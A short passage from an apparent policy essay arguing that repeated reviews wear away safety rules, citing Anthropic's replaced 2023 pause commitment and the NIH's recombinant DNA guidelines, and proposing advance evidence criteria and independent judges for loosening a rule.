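But each review gives people who dislike a rule another chance to remove it. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of removing a safeguard that is still needed. If the reviews are independent, the chance of losing the safeguard within ten reviews is about 65 per cent. Rule-makers can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would justify loosening a rule, and by having someone who does not benefit from the change judge that evidence. Anthropic did neither for its 2023 promise to pause. Its own leaders reviewed and replaced the promise, and competition was among the reasons they gave.

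Such a test is fair only if someone can carry it out. The NIH's original guidelines may have delayed the mouse experiments that later helped to justify relaxing the guidelines. A rule meant to last only as long as the danger has to allow experiments that could show the danger is small.
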